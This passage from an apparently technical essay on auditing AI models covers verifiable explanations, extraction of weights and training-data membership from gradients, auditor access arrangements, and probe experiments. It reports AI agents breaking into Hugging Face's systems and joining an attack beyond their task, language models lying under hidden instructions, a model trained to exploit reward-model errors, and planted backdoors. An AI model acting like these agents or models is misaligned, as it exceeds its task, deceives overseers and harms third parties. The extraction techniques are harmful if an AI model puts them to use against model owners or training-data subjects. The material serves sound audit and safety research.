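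These reductions in the number of queries require truthful decisions and explanations, an agreed explanation method, and an auditor who knows what type of model the company uses. The single-query result also requires a linear classifier, because a neural network's output might depend on a feature near one applicant but not near another.

A dishonest bank could return (4, 1, 1) as the counterfactual. Its only fault is that it is 3 units from the applicant's input, when the closest counterfactual is 2.45 units away. The postcode score is unchanged, and the bank's model does approve this input, so querying it would reveal nothing wrong. The auditor could look for a closer counterfactual by querying random points within 3 units of the applicant's input. The model would approve about 2.4% of those points, so finding one would take about 42 queries on average. With 20 features and the same two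 distances, the model would approve only about one point in a million.

Checking an anchor can also take more queries than testing without one. Under the bound in *XAudit*, estimating an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries, compared with the 300 pairs for random testing. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the company is likely to lie. An auditor can't detect a company that answers every query from a different model, so they suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead.

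### Proving that the company did the calculation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to address the problem of opposed interests. In this system, the company publishes a commitment, a string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later substitute other weights that match it. With each explanation, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on hidden numbers is correct without revealing them.

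For each loan application, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof of four things:

- The committed weights produced the decision.
- The same weights produced the outputs for LIME's altered copies of the application.
- Random numbers from both the bank and the applicant determined those copies, so the bank couldn't choose convenient ones.
- The linear model is close to the best fit for those outputs, and the explanation reports its largest coefficients.

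Along with the linear model, the bank supplies a second set of numbers that limits how much any other fit could improve on the model. The proof shows that this limit is small, without repeating the search for the best fit.

The applicant can see the network's architecture but not its weights. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal, though that can be a lot. In the loan example, the truthful counterfactual reveals the relative sizes of all three weights. An applicant can check the proof without collecting other people's explanations.

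Yadav and colleagues measured the computing resources required on a server with 64 processors, using 300 altered copies per explanation. The BorderLIME variant explains a nearby input that receives the opposite decision, rather than the original input.

| Model and method | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
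| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

This overhead would be acceptable for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. On the largest dataset, which has 23 features, such a network has fewer than 700 parameters, while the small retriever DRAGON has about 110 million. The system also proves only LIME explanations. A proof of integrated gradients would have to cover the backward pass as well. Attention weights might be easier to prove, since the model already computes them when producing its output.

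Cryptographers have proved that much larger models produced particular outputs. One pass through GPT-2 involves more than 100 million multiplications. According to *NanoZK* (2026), earlier systems handled only small models, needed data-centre GPUs or took about an hour on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* is designed for settings where a proof can take minutes, and it hides the weights and activations from the auditor. It proves that a particular model produced an output, but doesn't explain the output. Even if each proof took only a minute, proving the outputs for LIME's 300 altered copies one after another would take five hours.

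*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead uses commitments to let the auditor spot-check individual parameters of the model and steps of the company's computation. The company has to reveal whatever the auditor checks. Secure hardware or a visit to the company could also tie an explanation to a particular model.

### Correct calculations can still mislead

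A valid proof shows that the explanation came from the committed model, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train that model to make biased decisions and give innocuous explanations. The proofs would still be valid because the company would be computing the explanations correctly.

They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular method for building models out of decision trees. The proof shows that the company has a dataset from which the stated training procedure produces the committed model, and keeps both secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training for large language models. Such a proof could reveal that a company departed from the stated procedure, but it doesn't show that the data were fair, and an auditor can't check that without seeing the data.

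An explanation can also be uninformative even when the company is honest. A proof would confirm the zero gradients of the saturated function from earlier, or a LIME explanation based on altered copies that all got the same decision. BorderLIME makes the LIME problem less likely, but its proofs take about four times as long to generate.

The same limit applies to proofs about training data. *ZK-Value* (2026) takes seconds or minutes to prove scores for how much each training example is worth to a model. The scores approximate Shapley values, and the proof doesn't test whether the approximation is faithful.

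*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) takes another approach, judging scores for training examples by how well they predict the model's behaviour after training on different subsets of the data. A third party can check the company's scores by retraining the model, and the number of retrainings needed doesn't depend on the number of examples. This requires access to the training process, which a company may be no more willing to give than the weights.

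An auditor can test the effect of input features by querying the model with altered inputs, which requires no retraining. The auditor still needs to know that the answers come from the model the bank uses for real applicants. The bank could show this with a cryptographic commitment to that model and a proof for each answer.

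## Why developers withhold internals, and how access can be given

A developer that let auditors compute attributions themselves would have much less to prove. Developers of large proprietary models rarely allow this, partly because every explanation reveals something about the model.

### What a gradient gives away

The insurer from earlier charges £300 per past claim and £2 per year of age, so the gradient of the premium is (300, 2) for every driver. A customer who receives this gradient as an explanation learns the whole formula except for any fixed charge, which they can work out from one quote.

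The same is nearly true of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability $p$. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that each gradient value is the corresponding weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$. If the model returns a probability of 0.8, that factor is 0.16, so a gradient value of 0.48 means a weight of 3.

A network with a hidden layer takes a few more gradients. The small network used earlier to explain LRP was

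$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) + 2\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

The model's gradient is (3, −1) at the input (3, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 3). The second ReLU switches off between these two points, and the gradients differ by (2, −2), which is that neuron's input weights, 1 and −1, multiplied by its output weight, 2. At (−3, 1) both ReLUs return 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). Comparing this with the gradient at (1, 3) gives the first neuron's input weights, 1 and 1. The differences don't show on which side of its switching point each neuron is active, but the model's outputs do.

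Milli and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for any number of hidden neurons. It searches along a random line for two nearby points with different gradients, and repeats the search once per neuron. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 parameters. An ordinary output supplies one number, so copying the network exactly takes at least about 78,500 outputs. A gradient supplies 784 numbers, so the minimum falls to about 100 gradients, and the algorithm needs only somewhat more. The proof assumes that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden neurons than inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) also finds that exact gradients identify a two-layer network, up to the order of its neurons.

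For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. The targets classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR10).

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

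For two deeper photograph classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to copy the model only about tenfold. They helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy the VGG11, so an outsider who guesses the wrong architecture may gain less. Keeping the data secret is a weaker defence. With random noise as the queries, ten gradients were enough to train a digit classifier to 84% accuracy, compared with 71% from 10,000 outputs.

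These experiments measured only how accurate the copies were, not whether their weights matched the target's.

Withholding gradients doesn't prevent copying either. The algorithm for two-layer networks also works with outputs alone, because enough queries can approximate each gradient. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) prove in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries* that queries are enough to recover any network of this kind in a feasible number of steps. Withholding gradients therefore mainly slows copying. Queries can't recover attention weights, though, and releasing a complete set would reveal at least how many layers and heads the model has.

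These are early results on small models. The advantage of gradients had already shrunk on a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, so the query counts can't be applied to a language model with billions.

Newer evidence shows that a language model's output probabilities can leak some details of its internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite a 2024 study by Carlini and others that used these probabilities to work out details such as the size of a model's hidden layers. This is possible because a language model computes its logits for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of activations. If that list has 2,000 numbers, every list of logits is a combination of the same 2,000 basic lists. An outsider who collects enough lists of logits can count how many are independent.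 This count gives the width of one layer, which is far less information than a copy of the model.

### What a gradient says about the training data

A gradient can also suggest whether a particular record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested this with a membership inference attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. The attacker has a set of records, knows that the developer trained the model on half of them, and tries to tell which half, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

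Training pushes a model's decision boundary away from the training records. The model is therefore usually confident about those records, and small changes to them hardly affect its output. New records more often lie near the boundary, where the output changes quickly. If the gradient is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) for one patient's record and (0.4, −0.6, 0.3) for another's, the attacker guesses that only the first was in the training data. To choose a cut-off, the attacker trains a similar model on similar data and finds the gradient size that best separates its training records from other records.

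| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models performed about equally well on their training records and on new ones, so there was little for an attacker to detect. The photograph classifiers had memorised much of their training data, but the size of the gradient varied so much between photographs that it hid the difference between training photographs and new ones. In tests on artificial data, the link between gradients and membership in the training data was clearest with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 features, and almost absent below 100.

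Shokri and colleagues also detected no further benefit from the explanation when the attacker already knew the model's loss on each record, which measures how wrong its prediction was. The gradient is therefore most useful to an attacker when the interface otherwise returns only a label, since probabilities already leak much of this information.

Integrated gradients leaked about as much as the plain gradient, while attacks on SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. But SmoothGrad explanations worked practically as well as plain gradients when Milli and colleagues used them to copy a model. Averaging over noisy inputs may therefore protect the people in the training data but still let others copy the model.

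Some explanations list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, instead of scoring the input's features. These leak far more information about the training data, and Shokri and colleagues could use them to reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies also give reasons for secrecy other than the risk that explanations leak information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving auditors access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information. Milli and colleagues add that people can game a model once they know how it works. For example, if page owners learnt that the ranker favoured numbers in titles, the owner of "Yoga Poses You Can Do in a Chair" could add a number to the title to raise the page's ranking.

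Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could also pass knowledge between these competitors without meaning to. An evaluator who can study a model's safety filters learns how to get past them. A malicious evaluator might use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack.

A copy of the weights would be a much greater loss. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer couldn't take it back.

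Some researchers think auditors can often do without internals. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which keeps proprietary code and data private and lets auditors repeat the same test after the developer retrains the model. They would add log-probabilities or other information when an audit needs it, but think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's position is reasonable for testing whether a postcode changes a loan decision, but not for finding which part of the network responds to the postcode.

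Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks of deeper access. They also suggest that its benefits might outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for giving access to the internals, since the assessments they have accepted voluntarily are mostly black-box tests.

### Access without a copy of the weights

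A developer can let an auditor compute gradients and attention weights without handing over the model. Arrangements for this differ in where the computation runs and what the auditor can take away.

| Arrangement | Can the auditor get gradients and attention weights? | What could still leak | Is it in use at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that runs the auditor's code | Yes | Weights, unless the interface limits its results | Not routinely for the largest models |
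| Trial on a mock model, then one real run | Yes, but with no adjustments during the run | The model's layout, and anything in the results | Possible on ordinary servers |
| Secure room at the company | Yes, if a machine there runs the model | What the auditor remembers | In small investigations |
| Secure hardware | In principle | Anything in the results | Not yet practical for large models |

A developer can provide an interface for the auditor's code, which is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues propose. Because the auditor's code can change the backward pass, it could compute even AttnLRP scores.

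The developer has to restrict what the code sends back, because an unrestricted gradient can reveal weights. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations below it before applying its ReLU, and the gradient of that sum with respect to those activations is the list of the neuron's weights. In the small network, an auditor who asked for the gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ would get the weights (1, −1). Repeating the request for every neuron would copy the layer.

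The developer could let the code compute any gradient but release only one score per word. An explanation of a 300-word page would contain 300 numbers, so it would take about 233 million such explanations to release as many numbers as a 70-billion-parameter model has parameters. Someone could train a useful imitation of the model with far fewer explanations, so limiting the number of requests would still make sense. Charnock and colleagues also suggest logging what auditors do and giving them accounts that expire automatically.

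These limits make exploration harder. An auditor who suspects that one attention head tracks numbers in titles needs to see that head's weights, and a score for each word won't show them. The developer might also read the auditor's code and find out what the auditor is looking for.

An auditor can write and debug the analysis program on a mock model with the same architecture as the real one but random weights. The developer then reads the program, runs it on the real model and checks the results before releasing them. Because the auditor never has direct access to the real model, less can leak than through an open interface. However, the auditor still learns the architecture, which some developers also keep secret.

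The auditor also has to make every choice in advance. The program can add points for integrated gradients if the scores don't add up, but the auditor can't anticipate every result. If "10" got the highest score for the yoga page, the auditor would want to change the title and try again, and would have to ask for another run. The auditor would also need some assurance that the developer ran the program on the deployed model, such as the cryptographic commitments described earlier.

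The auditor can work in a **secure room** at the company, under supervision and without taking data away. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for sensitive reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company could show its most sensitive information to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor in the room could adjust an analysis as results came in, which a single run doesn't allow. But the auditor also needs a machine that can run the model, because documents alone aren't enough to compute a gradient.

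**Secure hardware.** A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer could load the weights and the auditor could load the program, without either seeing what the other loaded. The results could still reveal some of what was loaded, so they would need the same limits as results from an ordinary interface. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must probably become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

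### What auditors get in practice

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers granted deeper access, it was usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely became public. Developers could also strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

In the same month, Charnock and colleagues described evaluators who could often only query a model, though they could sometimes also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Time can also be limited, as when Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

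*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes more generous access. It says that trusted third-party auditors typically have grey-box access and regulators have grey-box or white-box access, while outside researchers have only black-box access. Its examples of third-party work include assessing documentation and evaluation protocols, and testing for safety problems under controlled conditions. None of these requires a gradient, so we can't tell from the label "grey-box" whether an auditor could compute one.

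An outside regulator investigating an incident depends on the provider for anything beyond inputs and outputs, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun know of no standard procedure for requesting it. Systems also rarely store their activations, so that evidence may be gone. An investigator can recompute activations and gradients later, but only with the same version of the model and the full text it was processing, including any documents it had retrieved. If the provider has updated the model without announcing it, gradients computed on the new version may not explain the old decision.

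### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

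- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI had originally planned two days.
- They had seven questions to answer, about events between 26 June and 13 July.
- They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
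- METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, some of which they already had. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the extra data greatly strengthened the findings. But OpenAI's first search had determined what the researchers could see in their first two visits.

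As Goyal and colleagues note, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Attribution might have helped with one of the investigation's main questions, why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. An LRP variant could have scored how much each message from other agents pushed a particular agent towards joining. The researchers had the messages and the agent's written reasoning, but without the model they couldn't compute those scores or even delete a message and see whether the agent still joined.

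They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no case of the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

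METR has since gone further, asking that outside experts be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Running a model would at least let them test it with part of the input removed, but computing gradients would also require access to its internals.

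### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Such evaluators could learn far more about a company than visitors with a fixed list of questions, but the METR investigation showed that working inside a company doesn't guarantee access to a model's internals. Embedded evaluators will be able to check an attribution only if their terms let them run the model and read its gradients or activations.

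Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two could work together on feature attribution. An embedded evaluator could publish the method, the baseline and the highest-scoring words, and outside auditors could then change those words and query the public model to see whether its output changed as expected.

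### What the law requires

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. This wording is broad enough to cover gradients and activations, but doesn't mention them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to act for it, but the article gives no right of access to journalists, universities or rejected loan applicants.

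The code of practice that accompanies the Act says that companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, and the code doesn't say concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They propose matching these standards to three levels:

| Standard in the code | Proposed access | When it might suit |
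|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Queries and minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| State of the art | Some internals, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information | A model that is significantly more capable |
| More innovative | Full internals and comprehensive information | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

This is the researchers' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If companies adopted this interpretation, auditors could count on getting gradients only at the highest level of access. A grey-box audit might provide some activations, but not necessarily the attention weights of every layer.

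American rules require less. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares outcomes between groups, which doesn't require gradients. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say the definition was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but, as Cen and Alur note, explicitly doesn't require them to divulge trade secrets in doing so.

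## What access to internals adds to an audit

Auditors can rarely count on access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors miss a great deal without it. Most of their argument is about finding faults, and only a small part is about explaining individual decisions, which is what feature attribution does.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the limits of queries. A query can reveal a failure, but no finite set of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Queries are especially likely to miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger.

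An auditor with access to the internals can search for such failures more efficiently. The gradient shows which small changes to an input would push the model fastest towards a wrong output, so a program doesn't have to try changes at random. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Neither technique gives a score for each feature.

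The activations can also show what information a model represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for pandering in its conversations, but one who can also see the activations can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than the conversations alone could give that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

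This test could show that a chatbot's answers don't depend on the user's politics, but I doubt it often would. A language model that has just read "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact somewhere, even if it gives everyone the same answers. To find out whether the fact affects the answers, the auditor has to change it and compare the results. Changing it in the prompt requires only queries, not access to the model's internals.

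### The claim about single decisions

The part of the argument that concerns individual decisions runs as follows:

1. People harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, and the explanation should be accurate.
2. Without internals, an auditor can attribute a decision to input features only by altering the input and observing the output.
3. Explanations made this way are often misleading, and can fail to identify which features caused the output.
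4. With internals, an auditor can also use gradients, and can describe the decision in terms of concepts that the model represents.
5. White-box access therefore expands and strengthens the set of tools for explaining decisions.

The right to an explanation isn't by itself a reason to use the model's internals. A rejected loan applicant may mainly want to know what would have changed the decision, and the bank can find that out by running the model on altered applications.

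Altered inputs mislead only in some cases. If someone deletes "10" from the yoga page's title and the relevance score falls, the deletion caused the fall. The results can mislead when the altered text is unlike anything the model has seen, or when a program reduces many such experiments to one score per word. Gradient methods can mislead for the second reason too, because they also give one score per feature.

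Casper and colleagues add that a company can exploit black-box explanation methods to disguise harmful decisions. Gradients can also be exploited this way, because adding the same function to every logit can make a logit's gradient point in any direction without changing the output probabilities.

White-box access gives an auditor more tools, since an auditor with the internals can still run every test that uses queries. It strengthens the explanations only if gradient methods explain decisions more accurately than query methods do. The passage cites gradient methods but no comparison with query methods, and the comparisons described earlier had mixed results, with LIME ahead on some text datasets and integrated gradients ahead on photographs.

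The claim about concepts is stronger, because two models with identical outputs can represent different things, so queries can't show which concepts a model used. But this is a better argument for interpretability research in general than for heatmaps of input words.

According to Cen and Alur, one advantage of evidence from queries is that an auditor can attribute it definitively to the system. If the ranker lowers the page's score when the auditor removes "10", the company can't deny that its ranker lowered the score. But if the evidence is a large gradient for "10", the company can dispute the method, the baseline and the choice of output.

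Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes, for example, that the system complies with the law, decides in advance how much risk of a false accusation to accept, and then calculates how much evidence is needed. This works well for approval rates, but a heatmap doesn't come with a false-positive rate. They accept that queries also miss some things, including the developers' intentions.

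### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to measure how much access adds, and whether more queries or more computing power can replace it. In each audit, a small neural network called a probe receives the information available to the auditor and predicts the answer. The researchers varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe receives the model's prediction or reply, then also the logit or log-probabilities, then hidden layers, starting with those closest to the output.
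- **Data**, meaning the number of queries and responses available to the auditor.
- **Compute**, which they measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

| Audit question | Models audited | Data | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer return the response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
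| Is the reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

They trained the probe 64 times for each combination of resources, with different random choices in the data and training each time. The results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because a different way of using the same information might do better.

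### Estimating a fairness gap

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. Access to the hidden layers reduced the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

The gap in approval rates between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor estimates it by simply comparing approval rates for 50 people in each group, and both rates are near 50%. The typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.10. With 5,000 people in each group, it falls to 0.01. Reading the model's hidden layers for the same 50 people doesn't make the sample any larger.

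### Catching a substituted response

The auditor next had to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank might claim that its model would approve a rejected applicant, and support the claim with the response for a similar applicant the model approved. The simulated developer chose a nearby input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence.

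Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

With only the prediction, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. It had to judge models it had never encountered, and "approve" is a plausible answer from some model for almost any applicant. Averaged over the amounts of data and compute, adding the logit raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helped because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose.

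How much access the auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, regardless of confidence. These inputs were close to the decision boundary, so their logits were near 0, and the auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the logit alone.

A more careful developer could also falsify the activations, which in the experiment were real but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect several layers to be harder to fake than one output, but they didn't test a developer who tried to fake them. A cryptographic proof that the committed model produced this response to this input would address the problem more directly, without revealing any activations.

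### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one dishonest reply, Llama said that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table shows the largest probe's average AUROC for the four language models.

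| Information given to the probe | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Also a summary of the reply's log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

The hidden layer nearest the output added about 0.13 on average across all the settings, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave slightly better results than using 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

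The gain from internals also varied between models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access raised AUROC by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

These results probably overstate what an outside auditor would miss. The probe received the text as compressed word counts and had no reference source to check the facts. Every lie in this dataset is a wrong answer to a question the model can answer correctly, so an auditor who looked up Bishkek would recognise the lie without access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

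Access to internals would be more valuable where the auditor can't check the answer, but the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The table shows the results by type of lie, averaged over probe sizes.

| Unfamiliar type of lie | Model | Question and reply only | All six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
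| Choosing a wrong answer to a user with harmful intent | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Denying knowledge to a user with harmful intent | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Misdescribing its own character | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access still scored higher than the text alone in every row, but a score near 0.5 has no practical use. When the lie was a wrong choice of answer, probes for Llama and Mistral scored higher with the log-probabilities alone (0.570 and 0.558) than with all the hidden layers. When the probe used hidden layers, extra training data also slightly lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies, on average.

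Even Qwen's 0.870 is less impressive than it looks, because some of the honest replies in that test were just "Yes", while every lie was a denial. When the researchers kept only the denials, the score fell to 0.624, though that comparison included only 47 honest replies.

The probes may be detecting the instruction to deceive, which can leave traces in the activations but is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor would therefore need to test a lie detector on the kind of lie under investigation before relying on it.

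None of these experiments used feature attribution. The probes learned from activations and returned one answer, such as "lie", without scoring the words that led to it. The highest level of access included activations but not the gradients that most attribution methods need. The experiments support giving auditors activations for some tasks, but they don't show that heatmaps would improve an audit.

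### Planting faults for attribution to find

Researchers have tested attribution in audits more directly by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with misleading backgrounds or wrong labels, replaced some trained weights with random ones, and tested the classifiers on images unlike the training data.

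The attributions revealed a classifier's reliance on the background but didn't conclusively identify the mislabelled training examples. Methods that modify the backward pass didn't reveal the damaged weights, as in the earlier randomisation tests. People who were asked to judge from the attributions whether a model was defective failed to identify the defective models. They relied mainly on the predictions, which an auditor can get by querying the model.

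The background fault was also easier to find than a real one would be, because the researchers knew what to look for. Their 2022 study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case by training models that demonstrably relied on a planted cue and checking whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that aren't visible as an object, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters.

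Attribution also raised false alarms in that study by suggesting that models relied on the cue when they didn't. An auditor who trusted such a result could accuse a developer of a fault that doesn't exist. The auditor could check by removing the cue and querying the model, but would first have to guess what the cue was.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors, or trojans, in an image classifier. The trigger for each was a small patch, a visual style applied to the whole image, or a natural object. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger. A real auditor wouldn't have such images, but even with them the methods often failed to identify the trigger.

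A heatmap explains one input, so it can't reveal a trigger that is missing from every image the auditor tries. The study therefore also tested methods that use the model to generate images that provoke a chosen output, which don't require the auditor to already have an image containing the trigger. A gradient is probably more useful for guiding this kind of search than for drawing a heatmap when the trigger is unknown.

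### A model with a hidden objective

An auditor may also want to know what a model's training taught it to pursue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which grade language models' answers during training. They asked four teams to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without telling them about the objective.

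All three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only query the model through an interface, did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret.

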